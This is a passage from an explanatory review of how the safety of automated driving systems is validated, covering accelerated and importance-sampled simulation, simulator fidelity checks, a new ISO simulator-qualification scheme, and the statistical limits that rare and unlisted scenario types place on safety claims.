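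### What accelerated testing has achieved

*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to cut-ins. Equipped cars in Ann Arbor, Michigan, had recorded 403,581 lane changes, and the gap was closing in about 174,000 of them. The researchers fitted distributions to the speed of the car cutting in, the gap and the time to collision. They then simulated a car with adaptive cruise control and emergency braking, which they modelled on a 2011 Volvo, and estimated how often a cut-in led to a conflict (the two cars coming too close), a crash or a moderate-to-fatal injury. They stopped the simulations once the margin of error at 80% confidence was down to 20% of the estimate.

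| Event | Miles of ordinary driving needed | Miles in accelerated simulation | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 | 16.4 | about 2,800 |
| Crash | 47.1 million | 4,020 | about 11,700 |
| Injury | 47.0 million | 2,530 | about 18,600 |

Importance sampling accounts for only a small part of these speed-ups. For conflicts, it cut the number of simulated lane changes from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. The remaining factor of about 170 comes from skipping the driving between lane changes. A cut-in with a closing gap occurred once every 7.6 miles, but the simulator ran only the few seconds of each manoeuvre. Any scenario test skips the driving between manoeuvres, with or without importance sampling. Zhao, Lam and colleagues acknowledge both sources of acceleration. Their estimate covers only one scenario type, so it is a single θᵢ in the weighted sum. It also excludes perception failures,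 because the simulated car has no perception software.

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) tested whole driving systems, including one that steered from simulated camera images. The scenario was about 2 kilometres of a Californian motorway with five other cars, driven by neural networks trained to imitate recorded drivers. The sampling could alter the cars' starting positions, angles and speeds. It could also change how they drove by altering 404 numbers inside the networks. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a small threshold.

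The cross-entropy method shifted sampling toward scenarios in which other cars boxed in the ADS and the cars behind it drove about 20% faster. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as ordinary sampling. This gain is close to the factor of 16 for conflicts, and it is a more realistic guide to the benefit of importance sampling than the headline figures in the thousands.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reported much larger gains. In its simulated traffic, the other cars drive naturally most of the time, but a neural network occasionally makes one of them maneuver aggressively, such as by cutting in. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) had already shown that sparse changes of this kind could greatly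 reduce the miles needed. The network was hard to train because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and provides no information about crashes. The 2023 method discards those moments, and in one training comparison it removed 99.3% of the time steps.

On 400-metre drives along a two-lane highway, ordinary sampling needed 190 million tests to reach the chosen precision, while the new method needed an average of 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. Both methods simulated the same 400 metres, so none of this reduction came from skipping driving. The method was also about 1,000 times faster for a second driving model, without retraining.

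The ADS crashed in 0.32% of the hostile tests, but in only 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ of the natural ones. The crash rate estimated from the hostile tests would therefore have been about 20,000 times too high without the weights, but with them it matched the rate from the natural tests. This comparison is slightly less exact than one might expect from 234 million natural tests, because at that rate they contain only about 37 crashes.

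Feng and colleagues also drove a real automated car among simulated traffic on two test tracks. They report speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times across the simulations and track tests.

These experiments compare a fast estimate with a slow one for the same model of traffic, so if the model is wrong, both estimates are wrong. O'Kelly and colleagues say that their failure probability is meaningful only to the extent that the traffic distribution can be estimated, though they expect the method to find dangerous scenarios even with an inaccurate distribution. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, say that making simulated traffic match the real frequencies of rare events is a long-standing problem. They trained a deep-learning model on recorded vehicle paths to improve the match.

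Testing is also harder to accelerate in long and crowded scenarios. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* warns that the weights can then vary so much that importance sampling becomes severely inefficient, and that many existing methods handle only short scenarios with few other road users. According to Zhao and colleagues (2025), most statistical work on AV safety estimates failure rates for particular scenarios, not for a whole ODD.

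A more recent method is designed to need only a small, fixed set of tests. Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, started with 55,920 ordinary 15-second segments and 90 crashes, all from a large American study of human driving. Their algorithm chose 118 cases spread widely over the data, including its rare extremes, and weighted them so that together they resembled the whole collection. The method uses the results on these cases to calculate a score that compares the ADS with human drivers, where 2.5 means 2.5 times the risk of a crash.

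This is attractive for a regulator, who could run 118 tests on a track or in an independent simulator. But passing 118 scenarios drawn at random would show only that an ADS's failure probability is below about 2.5%. To claim more, an assessor must assume that the ADS would get the same result in the untested cases that each test represents. The 90 crashes also happened to human drivers, and an ADS may fail in quite different situations. Qian and colleagues left out single-vehicle incidents, so their tests would not detect an ADS that swerves off an empty road.

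### What happens when the sampling misses a failure region

Suppose the ADS in the example of 10,000 cut-ins has a second defect. It occasionally fails to detect a white van against a bright sky, whatever the gap, and this makes it fail in one in 10,000 of the cut-ins that are not tight. The true failure probability is now about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, six times as high as before.

When half the runs are devoted to tight cut-ins, there is about a 61% chance that the other 5,000 contain no failure from the new defect. In that case, the engineers see about 100 failures, all in tight cut-ins, and estimate a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 10%. Despite the small standard error, this estimate is only a sixth of the true rate.

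Running an even larger share of tight cut-ins makes this worse. If they make up 99% of the runs, the chance of missing the second defect rises to 99%. Yet the engineers see about 198 failures, so the standard error falls to 7%. It doesn't reflect the second defect because they calculate it from the variation among their runs, none of which shows that defect.

Importance sampling is still unbiased in the technical sense that its estimates would average out correctly over many repetitions. In the other 1% of cases, a run hits the white van, receives a weight of about 100, and raises the estimate to about 0.01, more than 80 times too high. A developer normally makes only one estimate, which will almost certainly be too low. If the engineers leave out ordinary cut-ins altogether, even the average over many repetitions will be wrong.

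The cross-entropy method is vulnerable to this because it uses the worst runs so far to adjust its sampling. If the only bad runs in the first few batches are tight cut-ins, it shifts the sampling towards them and away from the white van.

Published experiments show signs of underestimation. O'Kelly and colleagues reported eight comparisons with ordinary sampling, four for each driving system. Importance sampling gave the lower estimate in seven of them, and in two the difference was about 2.5 standard errors. For the camera-based system at a threshold of 0.24 seconds, importance sampling estimated 19 dangerous runs per 100,000 and ordinary sampling estimated 43. The eight results are far from independent, since a run that falls below 0.22 seconds also falls below 0.24, and chance could explain them. Feng and colleagues found a clearer case. When they trained the network on the traffic it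 was generating, the simulated cars caused more and more crashes, but the weighted estimate fell below the true crash rate. They avoided the problem by collecting the training data with a separate, fixed policy.

A simple precaution is to keep drawing some scenarios from the natural distribution. If a tenth of the runs always come from f, no weight can exceed 10, so a single unexpected failure can't dominate the estimate. These runs also provide an independent check. With 1,000 natural runs and no failures outside the known region, the rule of three puts the rate of unknown failures below 3 in 1,000. This bound is far weaker than the 7% standard error seemed to imply, but it doesn't depend on having guessed where the failures are.

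### Which kind of testing leaves the safer system?

Developers also test to fix the faults they find. Either scenario-based testing or mile-based testing, in which scenarios arise in their natural proportions, can lead to the safer system. A model from Zhao and colleagues (2025) shows when each method does better.

The simplest version of their model has one defect, which gives the ADS a failure probability of q. If any test reveals the defect, the engineers remove it completely and the failure probability drops to zero. After t mile-based tests, the expected failure probability is

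q × (1 − q)ᵗ,

because the defect survives only if all t tests miss it. In scenario-based testing, type i gets tᵢ tests, and each has a chance dᵢ of revealing the defect. The expected failure probability is then

q × (1 − d₁)^t₁ × (1 − d₂)^t₂ × … × (1 − dₙ)^tₙ.

If the defect is equally easy to find in every type, with detection chance d, scenario-based testing results in the safer system whenever d is greater than q, that is, whenever the engineers are better than chance at choosing scenarios that expose the defect.

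If the defect affects only type k, and the tests within that type follow their natural mix, each of those tests has a q / pₖ chance of detecting it. If the tests are split equally among n types, scenario-based testing is more likely than mile-based testing to detect the defect when type k makes up less than 1/n of real driving, and less likely when it makes up more.

The table applies the formulas to illustrative numbers. In every row, q is 10⁻⁵ before testing and each method gets 100,000 tests. The scenario library has 100 types with 1,000 tests each.

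| Where the defect causes failures | Chance that a relevant scenario test reveals it | Expected failure probability after mile-based testing | Expected failure probability after scenario-based testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rare type (0.1% of driving) | 1 in 100 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| One common type (10% of driving) | 1 in 10,000 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| All types, and the tests use difficult values | 1 in 10,000 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
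| All types, but the tests use easy values | 1 in a million | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

Scenario-based testing does far better than mile-based testing when the engineers test the scenario types where the defect appears, but it hardly improves the ADS when they don't. The result of mile-based testing doesn't depend on where the defect is. With 100,000 tests and a single defect, the highest expected failure probability after mile-based testing is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, because a more frequent failure would almost certainly show up and a much rarer one would add little to the failure probability even if the defect remained. Scenario-based testing has no comparable limit, since a defect that appears only in an unlisted scenario type will remain however many tests are run.

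The model leaves out that real systems have many defects, that repairs can be incomplete or introduce new faults, and that a road test costs much more than a simulated one. Since developers don't know where the remaining defects are, they have good reason to divide their tests between simulation and the road.

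## Does a pass in simulation mean a pass on the road?

Importance weights correct for how often a scenario occurs, but not for a wrong pass/fail result. If the ADS stops in time in simulation but the real car would crash, the run still counts as a pass, whatever its weight.

Simulator fidelity is how closely simulated results match what the same system would do in the real scenario. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways a simulator can mislead. It can give false alarms, where the ADS fails in simulation but would pass in reality, which wastes engineers' time. It can also give false confidence, where the ADS passes in simulation but would fail in reality, so the defect stays in the car.

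### What the simulator has to get right

A driving simulator combines models of the sensors, the vehicle's motion and the other road users. An error in any of them can hide a failure. Take the earlier cut-in with a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of 10 m/s, and suppose that the simulated ADS starts braking after one second and decelerates at 8 m/s². By the braking formula, the gap that remains is

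20 − 10 × 1 − 10² / (2 × 8) = 3.75 metres,

so the ADS passes. But the simulated camera image may be too clean. If spray and glare on the real road delay detection by another half second, the ADS uses up five more metres and hits the other car. The simulated tyres may grip too well. If worn tyres on a wet road allow only 4 m/s², braking takes 12.5 metres instead of 6.25, and the cars collide again. Or the simulated driver behind may always brake in time, while a real one looking at a phone runs into the back of the ADS.

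The practitioners Song and colleagues interviewed found lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour costly or difficult to reproduce in simulation. Some discussed 3D Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a scene from photographs, but still had trouble with reflections, materials and objects that change shape. They also described differences between the development computer and the car. Developers may have to compress a neural network to run it on the vehicle's hardware. They then repeat the simulated tests because the compressed network could behave differently.

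More realism does not always make verdicts more accurate. As Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues point out, a better image may leave the behaviour of the ADS unchanged, while a small timing error can reverse a verdict near a braking threshold. In the cut-in above, an extra delay of 0.375 seconds uses up the whole margin. The interviewees judged a simulator's fidelity by its intended use. Simple graphics may be adequate for testing a planner that receives the positions of other cars directly from the simulator, but such a test does not cover how realistic perception errors affect the planner.

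### Does a validated simulator stay valid for new software?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued in 2017 that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving policy (the part of the software that decides what the car does). They therefore held that comparing the same software's accident rates in the simulator and on the road doesn't solve the validation problem.

Suppose a policy π has an accident probability of p on the road and p̂ in the simulator, and someone has somehow shown that the two differ by less than 10⁻⁹. The developer then replaces π with a new policy, π′, which with probability 10⁻⁸ does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. Perhaps it brakes briefly before changing lanes, and the driver behind swerves. If the simulated drivers don't react this way, the simulator misses an accident probability of 10⁻⁸, ten times the bound shown for π.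 The simulator was still accurate for π, which never braked that way.

If the probabilities are per hour, showing agreement to within 10⁻⁹ for even one policy would take about three billion hours of driving without an accident, by the rule of three. A developer who could collect that much evidence for every new policy would have little need for the simulator.

The thought experiment shows that agreement between simulation and the road for one policy does not guarantee agreement for the next. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues go further and call it "rather likely" that the simulator would lack the reaction, but they offer no data on how often this happens. The claim that validation is equally hard in both cases also assumes that overall accident rates are the only evidence about the simulator.

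Engineers can check many parts of a simulator separately. They can measure a car's braking distance on wet asphalt, or how strongly a dark coat reflects lidar pulses, and compare the measurements with the model. Tyre grip does not depend on which policy controls the brakes, so these results also hold for π′. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider vehicle control well understood and think developers can validate sensing offline with large labelled datasets. Their objection therefore applies mainly to the reactions of other road users, for which there is no equivalent test.

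However, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues warn that accurate components do not necessarily make an accurate system, because timing, correlated errors and feedback affect how the components interact. If a small steering error moves the car half a metre to the left, its camera view changes, which may change the next steering command. A new policy can also take the car outside the conditions in which engineers validated the components. A tyre model validated in gentle bends may be wrong for an emergency swerve.

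### Tests run both ways

The clearest recent comparison, *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), used a small model car. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco built a digital copy of the car and its indoor tracks, then ran matching tests in simulation and on the real tracks. One driving system was modular, with separate software for planning, control and detecting obstacles from depth measurements. The other was an end-to-end neural network that they had trained to steer from real camera images. Both had to stay on the track and avoid stationary obstacles.

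They also tried two intermediate set-ups. In one, the real car drove on the real track but received only simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, they inserted virtual objects into the car's real sensor data. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car off the track.

| System and course | Real track | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
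|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard obstacles | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |
| End-to-end, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard obstacles | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |

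On the easy course, the simulator looked perfectly accurate for both systems. On the hard course, it gave false confidence about one system and false alarms about the other, even though both faced the same track and obstacles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues said this could happen when a developer changes the policy, although here the two systems also used different sensors.

The errors came mainly from sensing, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had considered the easier part. When the experimenters gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs on the real track as well as in simulation. The average distance between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25 metres. The experiment included no other road users who could react to the car, so it did not test that half of the objection.

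It also shows how a check on one component can mislead. The simulated car's turning radius was 45% too small in left turns but only about 14% off in right turns. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco suspect that the digital copy had been tuned on right turns. An engineer who tested only right turns would have thought the steering much more accurate than it was.

There were very few runs. Even if the modular system were equally likely to fail on the real track and in simulation, all four failures would occur in the real runs about once in 26 times. A toy car in a laboratory is also a poor guide to how often a commercial simulator gives the wrong result. Mixed reality produced the same failure counts as the real track on every course, which makes it a promising compromise, but it loses much of simulation's speed because it needs a real car driving in real time.

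Direct evidence of this kind is scarce. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 studies on the gap between simulated and real driving tests, 179 of which tried to reduce it. The reviewers sorted the measurements into four families: sensor data, vehicle motion, ADS behaviour and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies used measurements from more than one family, and only three used all four. Even those three may not have traced a sensor error through to a changed test verdict. The reviewers also caution that two simulators can produce matching results that differ from those on the road.

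### Comparing failure rates

Zhao and colleagues propose a statistical check that they call risk estimation fidelity. It compares two estimates of the failure probability per scenario, θ̂ʳ from real tests and θ̂ˢ from simulated ones. The simulator passes if

Pr(|θ̂ˢ − θ̂ʳ| < ε) > 1 − α,

where ε is the largest difference the assessor will tolerate and 1 − α is the required confidence.

In their invented example, a failure is a near miss, ε is 0.02 and the required confidence is 0.95. The ADS has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 0.034, and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated scenarios, a rate of 0.0225. The simulated rate is 0.0115 lower.

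Some of that difference could be chance. The variance of an estimated rate θ̂ from t tests is about θ̂(1 − θ̂)/t, which gives 6.57 × 10⁻⁵ for the road and 1.10 × 10⁻⁵ for the simulator. The square root of their sum, 0.0088, is the standard error of the difference. Zhao and colleagues treat the difference as normally distributed around −0.0115. The probability that it lies between −0.02 and +0.02 is then

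Φ((0.02 + 0.0115) / 0.0088) − Φ((−0.02 + 0.0115) / 0.0088) ≈ 0.83,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Since 0.83 is less than 0.95, the simulator fails the check.

The assessor can first try running more simulations. In the example, 4,000 runs with 102 near misses raise the probability to 0.91. Most of that gain comes from the simulated rate happening to move closer to the road rate. If it had stayed at 0.0225, even an unlimited number of runs would have raised the probability only to about 0.85. The reason is clear from the three parts of the difference:

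θ̂ˢ − θ̂ʳ = (θ̂ˢ − θˢ) + (θˢ − θʳ) + (θʳ − θ̂ʳ).

Here θˢ and θʳ are the true rates in the simulator and on the road. The first term is the sampling error from simulated tests and the last is the sampling error from real tests, and each shrinks as more of those tests are run. The middle term is the simulator's bias, which only a better simulator can reduce. Zhao and colleagues then suppose that engineers improve the simulator and get 58 near misses in 2,000 runs, which narrowly passes.

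A larger run of 50,000 simulated scenarios then produced 1,415 near misses, giving a 95% confidence interval of 0.0269 to 0.0298 for the simulator's near-miss rate. The 500 road scenarios gave a rate of 0.034, which lies outside this interval, and the check had allowed the simulated and road rates to differ by up to 0.02. A reader who took the interval as an estimate of the road rate would be far too confident.

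A tolerance of 0.02 is also large relative to a rate of 0.034. Zhao and colleagues note that relative error often matters more than absolute error in a real safety case. They would also like a version that penalises missed hazards more than false alarms, since the present one penalises both equally.

Even when the failure rates match, the failures can occur in different scenarios. Suppose an ADS runs the same 1,000 scenarios on the road and in the simulator and fails 30 in each, but only 10 scenarios fail in both. The simulator then gets the failure rate right but misses 20 of the 30 road failures. For this reason, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues want testers to publish how many scenarios passed in both, failed in both, or passed in only one.

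### When both samples contain no failures

Near misses are common enough to compare, but serious crashes are not. Suppose the ADS has a serious crash in one of every ten million real scenarios. A sample of 500 road scenarios will almost certainly contain none, and if the simulator can't reproduce this crash, neither will its 2,000 runs. Both estimated rates and their estimated variances are then zero, so the simulator appears certain to meet any tolerance. A perfect simulator would very probably get the same result. By the rule of three, 500 road scenarios without a serious crash show only that the real rate is below 0.6%, which is 60,000 times the true rate in this example.

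Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that when failures are very rare, a small sample will usually contain none, and their check may then certify a simulator that misses them too. Passing is therefore weak evidence for the simulator, although failing is a good sign that either the simulator or the sample is unrepresentative. They say that showing a simulator is faithful also requires evidence about its physical models and the quality of its development. They leave the question of how to combine this evidence with test results to future work.

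Substituting near misses for crashes helps only if the two are related in the same way in the simulator and on the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that near misses are a good guide to crashes in difficult, rare cases. A simulator could reproduce late braking in ordinary traffic accurately but not model the glare that makes the ADS fail to detect a white van.

### Correcting simulated results with a few real tests

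A biased simulator can still be useful if its results correlate with real-world results. *Sim2Val* (2025) uses this correlation through a statistical technique called control variates.

Suppose engineers want the average closest distance between the ADS and other vehicles at intersections. They run the same 138 scenes on the road and in the simulator, and get averages of 6.0 and 5.5 metres. They then simulate many more scenes of the same kind, and the simulated average settles at 5.2 metres. The original 138 scenes were evidently a little easier than usual, since their simulated average was 0.3 metres higher. If real distances change by the same amount as simulated ones, the engineers can subtract 0.3 from the road average to get an estimate of 5.7 metres. The simulator's constant error of half a metre cancels out because they use only the difference between its two averages.

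The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between paired real and simulated results. With an unlimited number of extra simulations, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ² times the variance from real tests alone. A correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance, while a correlation of 0.5 removes 25%.

*Sim2Val* reconstructed logged drives in a simulator and compared the real and simulated drives on two measures, the closest distance to another vehicle and the average deviation from the centre of the lane. The real and simulated values had a correlation above 0.9 on both measures, and adding the simulated data to the real data reduced the variance of the estimates by up to 82.9%. For the closest distance at intersections, 138 real samples plus simulation gave as precise an estimate as 807 real samples alone.

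This partly answers the objection about new policies. A developer who changes the software can run another 138 real scenes and recalculate the correlation, which is far cheaper than repeating the whole road programme. But both measures are continuous, so every scene contributes information. If the measure is whether the ADS crashed, and none of the 138 real scenes contains a crash, the engineers cannot calculate a correlation, and the extra simulations do not improve their estimate of the real crash rate.

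### Simulators that generate the world

Some newer simulators use a world model, a neural network that has learned from recordings to predict what happens next. It can generate new camera images and traffic in response to what the ADS does, so a new policy can be tested in a world that reacts to it instead of following a script. However, the training recordings may not show how people respond to an unfamiliar manoeuvre, and the network can generate events that are physically impossible or that the tester did not request.

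*WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for deciding which of these runs count as evidence. It separates what the tester requested, what the simulator produced and what remains after an audit. If the tester asks for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night and gets cars in daylight, the run doesn't count towards the rainy-night total. If the ADS makes an emergency stop because the map has a disconnected road, the auditor labels the event an artefact and discards it. Repeats of the same failure count only once towards the variety of failures found.

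Testers can stop once recent runs add little valid coverage and reveal hardly any new kinds of valid failure, and the uncertainty about the failure rate is small. The share of artefacts must also stay below a limit, and every required condition must have been tested.

Cui and colleagues first applied the audit to 1,219 events from TeraSim, a simulator that generates dangerous traffic situations. They classed 690 (57%) as artefacts and only 230 as valid failures of the ADS. They then made 360 requests to DriveArena, which generates camera images with a world model, using two driving systems and six descriptions such as "fog dawn cyclists". DriveArena completed 304 of the requests and partly completed the other 56. Longer runs were more likely to be incomplete. For one driving system, complete runs fell from 84 of 90 at 5 seconds to 58 of 90 at 7.5 seconds, and in one group of 15 requests the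 driving system never responded, although a count of requests would have included all 15.

The evidence for the audit is mixed. When Cui and colleagues checked the labels on 141 events, they found no errors in identifying artefacts, but the full set of labels agreed in only 41% of cases, mainly because of disputes over what counted as a duplicate. Those disputes matter for a stopping rule that counts new kinds of failure. None of the 100 TeraSim events their method chose was an artefact, but its selection score already penalises events with a high artefact risk.

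The audit is also better at removing false alarms than false passes. A generated collision gives an auditor a reason to look closely, and they may find a fault in the map. But if the world model leaves out the glare that would have hidden a pedestrian, the run will look plausible and uneventful, and an auditor could easily label it valid and safe.

Cui and colleagues treat a failure as evidence about the driving system that produced it. Engineers have to generate new runs to test a different system, because the traffic and images may develop differently around it. Cui and colleagues do not claim that meeting their stopping rule establishes that a system is safe.

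### A standard for qualifying simulators

In November 2026, Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had issued ISO/PAS 34506:2026. It is the first international scheme for qualifying the simulators used to test automated vehicles. The University of Warwick and Transport Canada, the Canadian transport ministry, jointly led the work. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can issue more quickly than a full International Standard.

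The scheme assesses the simulator's performance, how its makers developed it and how testers use it. Covering all three makes sense because comparing results can establish little about rare crashes. Zhao and colleagues wanted to add evidence about development, among other things, to their statistics. Use matters too, because a simulator that is accurate enough for testing a planner may be unsuitable for testing a camera system. Qualification under the standard can support an application for approval under the new United Nations regulation on automated driving, but the regulation's own requirements still apply.

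The standard may need to change as simulators change. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a British self-driving company that contributed to it, welcomed a single recognised method but told Highways News that he looked forward to seeing it "develop further to cover the latest advances in simulation methods".

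## Can a finite library bound the rare events that matter for safety?

Even if a simulator gave the right result in every run, a developer claiming that the ADS almost never causes a serious crash would still need evidence about events too rare to turn up in testing, including kinds of events that nobody has listed. In the early 1990s, critics argued that no feasible amount of testing could supply such evidence for software. They were writing about systems such as aircraft controls, but the same arithmetic applies to cars.

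### How far testing can go

For the most critical equipment on airliners, the usual requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even a system that just met this requirement would have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in 30 years across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, and each aircraft has many such systems.

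They ask what an assessor can conclude from t₀ hours of testing without a failure. If the assessor starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, the chance that the system will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one. To show a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours, a test must run for a billion hours without a failure. An assessor can claim more only by starting with a strong belief that the system is reliable, and needs separate evidence for that belief.

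Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year. Their example is a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions. Engineers testing a single copy would wait more than a million years on average to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

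Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could repair a program repeatedly, track how fast its failure rate falls, and extrapolate. In an earlier experiment, six stages of repair reduced one program's failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing.

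A driving simulator can run faster than real time on thousands of computers, so these waiting times are less of an obstacle than they were. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. They argue that other doubts then matter more, such as whether engineers can trust the test equipment and the program that decides whether each run passes. For an ADS, these are the simulator and the pass criterion. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

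A system can be safe even if nobody could have proved it beforehand. Strigini (2025) notes that scheduled air travel is remarkably safe, but he objects to the claims people make about safety. In the 1980s, Littlewood was already asking how Airbus had turned its 10⁻⁹ requirement into a statement of fact.

### When repairs barely reduce the risk

Carnegie Mellon University engineer Philip Koopman uses two hypothetical cases in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) to show why testing a system and fixing its failures might not be enough. In both, an ADS encounters an unsafe surprise about once every million miles, and its developer drives a billion test miles and fixes everything that goes wrong.

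| | A few fairly common surprises | Many very rare surprises |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds that appear in a billion test miles | Nearly all | About 1,000 |
| Distance between surprises before repairs | 1 million miles | 1 million miles |
| Distance between surprises after repairs | Almost no surprises remain | 1.01 million miles |

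In the case with many rare surprises, the developer makes about 1,000 successful repairs and reduces the risk by 1%. Halving the risk would take about 69 billion miles of driving, or nearly 350 years at Waymo's recent rate of 50 million miles a quarter.

Surprises have a heavy tail when each kind is very unlikely but there are so many kinds that together they account for much of the risk. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that, with such a distribution, a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never achieve acceptable safety.

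Koopman's numbers are invented, and he puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in his slides. With 100 kinds of surprise, each would turn up about ten times in the billion miles, whereas with 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their kind. A developer could therefore tell which case is closer to reality by counting the events that occur only once, as in the Good-Turing estimate.

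Real debugging records show diminishing returns, though less extreme ones. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failures from tests of a military-style command and control system, in which faults were fixed as they appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them removes less risk.

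In the 2026 article *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman adds that familiar things can also combine to cause a surprise. At a fixed stop sign, the car should stop and then drive on when the way is clear, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. But if a construction worker is holding the stop sign on a pole, the car should wait until the worker turns it round. An ADS's training data may include thousands of poles, pedestrians and stop signs but never this combination. Such combinations are one reason Koopman expects a practically endless supply of rare cases.

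### Rare failures are also hard to train away

Henry Liu and Shuo Feng of the University of Michigan call a related problem the "curse of rarity". Developers improve a neural network by measuring how small changes to it would affect its performance, averaged over many examples. Nearly all examples of driving are uneventful and contain no useful information about avoiding crashes, but they still add random noise to the average.

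In a 2022 preprint of *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng calculate how much uninformative examples increase the variance of an average. Under a simplifying assumption about the noise, if only one example in a million is informative, an average over all the examples has at least a million times the variance of an average that sets the uninformative ones to zero. A developer who uses the plain average would therefore need at least a million times as many examples for the same precision.

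One proposal is to train only on the informative examples, as Feng and colleagues did with their simulated traffic, but somebody has to identify those examples. Crashes alone are not enough, because the network also needs near misses in which the car did the right thing. This approach helps only with dangers that appear in the data or the traffic model, so it does not help with a mattress on the road if neither contains one.

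### Adding the unlisted types to the bound

The weighted sum for θ, the failure probability per scenario, has one part for the scenario types in the library and another for the types missing from it.

Let u be an upper bound on the part for listed types. Let m be the missing mass, the share of real encounters that belong to unlisted types. Let c be the chance that the ADS fails in an encounter of this kind, averaged over the unlisted types. The unlisted part is then m × c, so

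θ ≤ u + m × c.

To illustrate, suppose that the developer has somehow shown that u is 10⁻⁸. Take m to be 0.0012, the Good-Turing estimate from the earlier example with 12 types seen once in 10,000 encounters. If nobody knows anything about c, it could be as high as 1, and the bound is

10⁻⁸ + 0.0012 × 1 ≈ 0.0012.

The unlisted types contribute 120,000 times as much to this bound as the listed ones. If the developer fixed every remaining failure in the library and u fell to zero, the bound would still be 0.0012.

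This figure is a limit on what the library can rule out, not an estimate of how dangerous the car is. An ADS that failed in every unlisted encounter would fail about every 2.3 hours, and its safety drivers would soon notice. Most unlisted encounters are probably harmless, but the developer knows this from road driving rather than from the library.

A failure probability of 10⁻⁸ per scenario is also a fairly modest target. If scenarios last ten seconds and the car averages 25 miles per hour, the car would fail once in about 7 million miles. In 2013, American drivers had a reported injury about every 1.3 million miles and a death about every 92 million. The target would therefore be good if each failure caused an injury, but far too weak if each caused a death.

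The developer could try to show that m is below 10⁻⁸ as well. By the rule of three, this takes about 300 million fresh encounters with no new type. At ten seconds each, they add up to about 830,000 hours of driving, which 100 cars could do in just under a year. A large robotaxi fleet could manage that much driving, but a run of 300 million encounters with no new type is much harder. Even if the true missing mass were only 10⁻⁹, there would be a 26% chance of meeting a new type during the run. The engineers would then have to add it to the library and start counting again. A person or software would also have to recognise every new type.

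Extrapolating from a smaller sample requires extra assumptions. Ohannessian and Mossel, in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, prove that no method can estimate the missing mass (the total probability of outcomes absent from the sample) to within a given percentage of its true value for every possible distribution. Engineers could assume that the frequencies of scenario types follow a particular curve, but they have not observed the part of the curve that matters.

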